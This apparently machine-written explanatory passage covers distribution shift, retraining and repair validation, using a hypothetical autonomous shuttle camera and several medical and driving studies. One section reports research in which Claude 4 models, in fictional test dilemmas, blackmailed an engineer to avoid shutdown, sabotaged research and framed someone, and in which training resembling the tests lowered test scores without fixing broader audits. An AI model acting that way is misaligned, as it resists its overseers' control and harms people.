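Removing healthy patients' images until the disease was equally common in both sources helped in 45 of the 47 cases, but training on the balanced pair beat training on a single hospital's data in only 33 of those. Where the second collection had already been useful, balancing often made results worse, probably because it discarded images.

The worst accuracies were very low throughout, with a median of 16% for pneumonia, so no hospital would have used these networks. Zech and colleagues had found that training on two sources gave higher average accuracy than training on either one. Both findings can be true because a network can improve for most patients while getting worse for healthy patients from one hospital or sick patients from another.

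The shuttle could develop the same fault. If its makers buy recordings made with a different camera in a second city, and the low-sun images in those recordings show mostly empty roads, the network may learn to treat that camera's colour tones as a sign that nobody is there.

### When the weak group gains little

Collecting more data from a particular group does not always improve a model's performance on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned partly trained models on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share in steps from 0 to 100%. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had been trained on none from that source.

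The usual rules of thumb did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. Patients with medical devices visible on their X-rays made up less than 20% of the original data, yet increasing their share brought no improvement. Some of the groups with the highest error rates also gained almost nothing. The researchers propose that a group's share matters when the model's internal features separate that group from the others. If the features overlap, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other. The researchers prove a limited version of this, for the case where only the network's last layer changes.

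The shuttle's 3% miss rate in low sun therefore does not show that adding low-sun images will reduce it. The makers can check whether the rate falls as they retrain the camera with 1,250, 2,500 and all 5,000 of the low-sun images they already have. Predicting the miss rate for much larger training sets is risky. Rolf and colleagues used 5,000 book reviews to choose the best mix of groups for larger training sets. On average, the mixes they chose gave the worse-served group a lower error than equal shares or the population's own shares did. But across ten attempts, the recommended share of one group in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

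Changing the training data can also improve a model in some conditions and make it worse in others. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested models that simulate physical systems and found that changing the training mix changed which conditions the models handled well, but did not improve them across all conditions.

### Language models: training on cases like the test

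The same question arises when developers train a language model to behave well. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the relevant training consisted of ordinary chat, while the tests had the model act on its own with software tools, so the training data was a biased sample of the permitted uses.

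They first wrote thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, each with an example of the model declining to do harm, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
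| Dilemmas like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on examples similar to the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The gains from training on advice conversations, in which a person faces a dilemma and the model only helps them think it through, did carry over to the audits, and the model trained this way had the best overall audit result of those compared. These conversations resemble the tests much less, and the largest test-like set had about 28 times as many examples.

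Data quality mattered a great deal. When the advice data was being prepared, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included dilemmas like the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

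Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as a specific trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. They object to it when the test is a proxy for a much broader failure, because the model then passes the test but still has the problem. They do not fully understand why some of the other training material works so well. Anthropic built the data, the models and the audits, and the experiments used mostly small and mid-sized models, so other developers may get different results.

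### Why rare conditions stay rare

Doubling a data set doubles the number of rare cases in it, but their share stays the same. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a paper by Waymo researchers about a data set of unusual driving situations, shows how small that share can be. The researchers automatically searched 6,391,012 miles of driving records and found 6,888 miles that met their criteria, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, or roughly 2,100 miles, which is 0.03% of the total.

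Pooling data sets does not necessarily help. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merged at least 14 driving data sets into about a million questions and answers. Police officers, ships and geese were still extremely rare, and the researchers judged that there were too few unusual cases. They then turned to Waymo's data set, which had already been searched for such cases.

Some conditions will be missing altogether. Suppose the shuttle could meet 10,000 different unusual conditions, each affecting one pedestrian in a million. Together they affect 1% of pedestrians. In a collection of 100,000 pedestrians, the chance that a particular one of these conditions never appears is

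(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

About 0.9% of the pedestrians in service would then be in conditions that the collection doesn't include. If the camera missed half of them, those misses alone would add 0.45 percentage points to the risk, nearly the whole limit. Doubling the collection would reduce that only to 0.41 points.

This makes a general ability to handle unfamiliar cases valuable, and the experiments on document search and images suggest that large datasets can improve it. Targeted recording can't prepare a model for a condition nobody has thought of.

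### Dataset size and the safety requirement

After retraining the camera, the makers have to measure again, in every condition, what share of pedestrians it misses. They cannot infer that share from the number of training images, and the old miss rates no longer apply. The 0.484% in the calculation is a forecast that depends on an assumed exponent, on the miss rate having no floor, and on the low-sun images resembling what the shuttle will meet.

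Enlarging a test set doesn't correct a wrong mix. Testing on a million pedestrians instead of 100,000, in the original mix, would narrow the margin of error around the old camera's 0.29% from 0.03 to 0.01 percentage points, but wouldn't bring the figure any closer to the winter risk. Shen and colleagues point to the same effect in surveys of vaccination and voting, where a larger biased sample made the estimate more misleading.

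Even if the forecast is accurate, it may leave too little margin below the limit. If the retrained camera's true winter risk is 0.484%, the staff would typically need to check about half a million encounters, or four years of service, to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.5%. The monthly assurance rule, which raises an alarm unless the evidence shows that the camera is within its limit, would raise one in about nine months out of ten. To reduce the winter risk to 0.29%, where that alarm is rare, the makers would need about 310,000 extra low-sun images, or 1.1 million extra images in the original mix.

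## Choosing a remedy after an alarm

Retraining a camera takes weeks or months, and when an alarm sounds the shuttles are still on the street. The operator and the makers can work in this order:

1. Make the service safe with measures available the same day.
2. Find out which route to failure is at work.
3. Choose a remedy that fits the cause.
4. Show that the system meets its requirement again before restoring the full service.

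*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives a similar sequence for robots and adds that the team should preserve the evidence before correcting anything. If the depot replaces every lens on the first morning without recording which shuttle had which, nobody can check later whether the lens was the cause.

### Making the service safe first

Handing control to a person takes time. If a remote operator needs five seconds to understand the scene, a shuttle moving at 8.3 metres a second travels 42 metres in that time, but its camera only has to detect people within 30 metres. A handover can therefore deal with a blocked road but not with a pedestrian the camera has missed. The person taking over also needs to know the hazard, the available actions and the time left, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*. The system should record whether it or the operator has control,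 because otherwise each may wait for the other to act.

Narrowing the declared domain is a suitable remedy when the alarm is based on months of counts. About three quarters of the shuttles' winter misses happen in low sun, so the operator could stop the service whenever the sun can shine into the camera. The table gives the risk for the pedestrians the shuttles would still meet under that restriction.

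| Low-sun encounters avoided | Old lens | New lens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61% | 1.51% |
| Half | 0.42% | 0.90% |
| Nine in ten | 0.24% | 0.34% |
| All | 0.19% | 0.19% |

A rule that avoids nine in ten of these encounters keeps either fleet within the 0.5% limit, so the operator can impose it before knowing whether the season or the lens caused the alarm. The rule only works if the staff know where the misses occur and the shuttle can recognise the excluded condition. The shuttle can calculate the sun's position from the clock and a map, but that won't reveal glare reflected from a glass building. The rule also stops the service on winter mornings and afternoons, when many people travel.

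### Finding the cause

The same observed shift can need different responses depending on its cause. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a change in the population may call for retraining or recalibration, while a fault in the data calls for repairing the affected table or pipeline (the software that collects and prepares the data). *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* lists missing values, wrong formats and software bugs as examples of such faults. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* notes that new testing protocols and different conventions for coding diagnoses can also shift hospital data.

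Singh and colleagues found such a fault in a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% when they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving a different population, and by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. The researchers identified one variable, the number of emergency department visits, as a possible explanation for both the change in inputs and the change in the relation between inputs and answers. A variable linked to both changes may have been defined differently in the new data, and the two hospitals had extracted this one differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, they no longer found a significant drop in any group from the change in inputs. Retraining might also have raised the accuracy, but it would have left the faulty variable in place.

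The shuttle's staff can compare miss rates by condition, by vehicle and by date, and match the result to a remedy.

| What is wrong | What the staff find | Remedy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases has changed | Shares have moved, miss rates have not | Narrow the domain, or retrain for the condition that became common | The shuttle does not recognise the excluded condition, or new data do not lower the miss rate |
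| The test mix was wrong | Shares differed from the test recordings from the first day | Recalculate the risk, then proceed as above | The new shares come from an unusual period |
| A sensor has changed | Misses rise only on vehicles with the new or worn part | Repair or replace the part | Other vehicles have the same fault but have not yet met low sun |
| The data pipeline is faulty | One input has gaps, odd values or a new definition | Repair the pipeline | A model retrained in the meantime has learned the faulty values |
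| The images are degraded in a known way | Noise or altered contrast in every image | Correct the images before they reach the model | The correction removes useful detail |
| Answers occur with new frequencies | More people, who look the same as before | Adjust the model's decision threshold | Needless stops increase |
| The relation between input and answer has changed | The same inputs lead to different outcomes | Retrain on cases recorded after the change | Old cases outnumber the new ones |
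| The model relies on a misleading feature | Misses cluster where the feature is absent | Record cases that break the link, then retrain | The model finds another shortcut |
| The design was never good enough | The risk exceeds the limit even with the original mix and miss rates | Redesign, for example with another sensor | The new part fails in the same conditions |

Several causes can be present at once. In winter with the new lens, replacing that lens lowers the risk from 1.51% to 0.61%, which is still too high.

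### When the alarm is benign

Suppose a monitor that compares images raises an alarm in the wet season. The staff check the month's 10,000 encounters and find 35 misses. The assurance rule allows up to 38, so the shuttles can stay in service.

Withdrawing the shuttles also has risks. At a miss rate of 0.35%, the earlier formula gives 0.007 expected collisions a month. If a human-driven minibus service replaces them and hits a pedestrian once every five years, or about 0.017 times a month, the expected number of collisions would more than double.

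*Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) objects to systems that stop making decisions whenever they detect a shift. Needless alarms can teach staff to ignore real ones, as they have with medical monitors, and a machine that stops acting is little use when nobody is there to take over. Harmless shifts are also easy to find. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) found that 190 of 428 inputs had shifted significantly in a set of 590,000 card transactions, but the fraud model's accuracy did not consistently fall.

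This argument applies only to conditions for which the staff have recent correct answers. If images unlike any in the tests trigger the alarm, the staff have no miss rate to rely on, and the caution Hodge and colleagues recommend is the better policy.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Subasri and colleagues used an alarm to decide when to retrain a model that predicted, every 24 hours, whether a patient in a Toronto hospital would die there within two weeks. They trained the model on records from 2010 to 2018, then replayed the records from March 2019 to August 2020 day by day. A detector compared the model's outputs over the latest 14 days with its outputs on earlier data. This comparison didn't require knowing which patients had died. When the detector found a shift, they trained the model further on data from recent patients.

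The best version updated every 120 days, used the previous 60 days of data and tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time for a shift. Longer training made the model lose what it had learned from earlier patients. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on more and more data from community hospitals steadily worsened performance at academic ones.

Subasri and colleagues report that updating a model after an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. But the fixed intervals ran from 7 to 60 days, so part of the advantage may have come from updating less often. They also report that the updated model's AUC during the pandemic was 0.44 higher than that of a model left unchanged. Because an AUC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, which is hard to reconcile with the AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 that the study gives for the patient groups it lists.

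Dasari reached the opposite conclusion about schedules in a study of 3,933 simulated runs. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and each new model took some time to enter service. The table shows the average accuracy on artificial data after the change, for models that stay fixed between retrainings.

| When the model retrains | Sudden change | Gradual change | Change that keeps reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
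| On a schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical test detects a change in errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold used up about two thirds to three quarters of its retrainings on chance fluctuations before anything had changed. The statistical test often failed to react to gradual change. Schedules did worse only when the change kept reversing, and that difference was not statistically significant. Schedules could also skip retrainings if the interval was shorter than the time a retraining took, because a new one could not begin until the last had finished. When a retraining took 520 steps and the schedule called for one every 500, the system skipped every other one.

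These results come from a simple linear model that received every correct answer immediately, so they may not hold for a camera or a hospital. Models that also learned from each new case did equally well under every policy, including no retraining. Learning from each case is less attractive for a safety-critical system, because every update creates a new version that somebody has to validate.

For the shuttle, planning retraining around the seasons works better than waiting for the alarm. The change-point detector takes about four months to detect the winter jump, so a camera retrained after the alarm would arrive in spring. The makers know when winter comes, so they can have the new version tested by autumn.

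The timing of retraining also depends on cost. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of the model's mistakes. An operator can make that trade-off while the risk is within the limit, but must act once the risk exceeds it, whatever retraining costs.

### Updating only the part that failed

Retraining a model for everyone can harm groups that it served well. Singh and colleagues trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance, and its accuracy fell by 13.7% in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the group their tests had flagged, using only the demographic variables, raised the AUC to 0.748. General retraining harmed one group, whose AUC was then 0.418, which is worse than guessing. After the targeted update, that group's AUC was 0.664.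 The confidence intervals for these two figures are wide and overlap, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

Lin and colleagues had the same problem with the network that predicts a small racing car's path for their safety monitor. When they retrained it on its worst errors, its predictions improved at corners but got worse on straight sections. Their monitor therefore keeps the old predictor and adds new ones. They sort the badly predicted stretches of driving into clusters of similar motion and train a separate predictor on each new cluster.

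The table shows the average error in predicted position for this car and for the second simulated car, which drove among other vehicles.

| | Original conditions | After the shift | With extra predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, strong sensor noise | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.055 |
| Racing car, five laser rays missing | 0.052 | 0.103 | 0.081 |
| Second car, five other vehicles | 0.332 | 0.634 | 0.268 |

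The method recovered least with missing rays, where only 30% of the monitor's errors were large enough to save, compared with 44% under noise and 84% with five other vehicles. A fault that causes many moderate errors therefore leaves this method few examples to learn from. The extra predictors also improve only the monitor, so the network that steers the car will make the same mistakes.

### Correcting the images

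Engineers can try to undo the damage to the model's inputs instead of changing the model. *DC4L* (Lin, Jang and colleagues, 2023) presents a program called SuperStAR that does this for batches of images. It measures their average brightness, contrast and entropy, and a simple classifier estimates whether correction is likely to help. If so, a second network picks one of seven operations, such as a noise filter or a contrast adjustment, or none. The program repeats this up to five times, stopping early once the batch has moved a tenth of the way towards clean images or when a step makes almost no difference.

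The researchers tested the correction on photographs that others had altered in 19 ways. The table shows accuracy before and after correction for an ordinary image classifier and for one trained on deliberately varied images.

| Images | Ordinary classifier | Classifier trained on varied images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74.5% → 74.5% | 75.3% → 75.3% |
| Shot noise (speckle, as in dim light) | 28.6% → 42.8% | 55.8% → 62.4% |
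| Altered contrast | 35.6% → 37.7% | 56.0% → 57.4% |
| Fog | 42.8% → 42.8% | 54.5% → 54.5% |
| Snow | 30.5% → 29.3% | 47.7% → 46.4% |

The largest gain in the study, on shot noise, recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy. Varied training helped more than correction, and combining the two helped most. SuperStAR took no action on fog or blur, and it slightly lowered accuracy on snow. An available contrast adjustment would have raised one classifier's accuracy on fog by about 4 points, but the stopping rule ended the process too early.

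Lin and colleagues also prove that the error rate on corrected images exceeds the original error rate by at most a multiple of the total variation distance between the corrected and original images. But the program measures a different distance, on grey images reduced to 5,000 numbers, so a small measured distance does not guarantee that the error rate will rise only slightly. The program can correct only the kinds of damage its operations address, and it needs a large batch of damaged images before it can correct any.

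Image correction might help a shuttle whose camera produces speckled images at night, but it would not help in winter, when each image is as good as before and only the mix of images has changed. A batch with more low-sun images could even cause the program to alter images that needed no correction. Filters also cannot recover a person whom glare has completely obscured.

### Recalibration and redesign

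Recalibration suits a change in how often each answer occurs. Suppose the detector gives a blurred upright shape a 20% probability of being a person, and the shuttle brakes at 30%. Then a tram stop opens and triples the odds that such a shape is a person. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, which become 3 to 4, or 43%, so the shuttle should now brake. The makers can either correct the probabilities or keep them and lower the braking threshold from 30% to 12.5%, which has the same effect.

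This requires no new training, but it works only if people look the same as before and the staff know the new frequency. The shuttle will also brake for more shapes that are not people. The staff should raise the *monitor's* alarm threshold only after checking its alarms against correct answers and finding them false.

Redesign is the remaining option when the camera cannot improve enough. The 0.5% limit assumed that the radar stops the shuttle for 9 in 10 of the people the camera misses. A radar that did so for 19 in 20 would double the permitted miss rate to 1%. The winter risk of 0.61% would then be within the limit, but the 1.51% with the new lens would still exceed it. To show with 95% confidence that the radar is this good, the makers need at least 59 encounters in which the camera misses someone, and the radar must stop the shuttle in all of them. The fleet's cameras miss about that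 many people in one winter month.

### Checking the repair

Suppose the makers add images of the 61 people whom the camera missed in one winter month to the training data and retrain. The new version detects 55 of them, and the makers report that they have fixed 90% of the failures. But the new version also misses 50 of the other 9,939 people, all of whom the old version detected. It therefore misses 56 people in total, or 0.56%, which is still over the shuttle's limit.

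The old version scored zero on those 61 cases, so any change to the network could only raise the score. The network may also have memorised the cases. They come from one month on particular streets, and the next failure may involve a different street or coat. Even a careful fix can fall short in service, as Waymo's second recall over closed lanes suggests.

The makers therefore need new cases of the failing condition. Under the separate limits set earlier, the camera may miss at most 1.8% of people in low sun. If the repaired camera's true miss rate there is 1%, the makers will typically need about 750 new low-sun encounters to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

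They also have to retest the conditions that worked before. On clear days the limit is 0.2% and the old miss rate was 0.1%, so showing that nothing has been lost typically takes about 5,400 encounters, seven times as many as in low sun. Stored recordings that were never used for training can supply most of these. Running both versions on the same recordings also shows which people only the new version misses, and staff can examine those cases one by one.

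*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests targeted tests after minor changes to a system and a full re-evaluation when its core behaviour or exposure to hazards changes. A better average benchmark score is not enough reason to release an update.

A new network also needs a new box monitor, because the old one was built from the old network's internal values. The new monitor's thresholds have to come from fresh recordings. The change-point detector can keep running through an update, because it counts misses in service whichever version is running. At the winter risk, its value more than triples each month, so it typically reaches 42 after three months and passes the alarm threshold of 120 in the fourth. If the staff restarted it with each routine update, every three months, it would usually go back to zero before it could raise an alarm. They should restart it only after they have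 acted on an alarm and validated the repair.

Finally, the final test becomes less reliable each time the makers reuse the recordings they set aside for it. If they test five inadequate repairs on the same recordings, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can reach about 23%. After a few failed attempts, they need new recordings for the next test.
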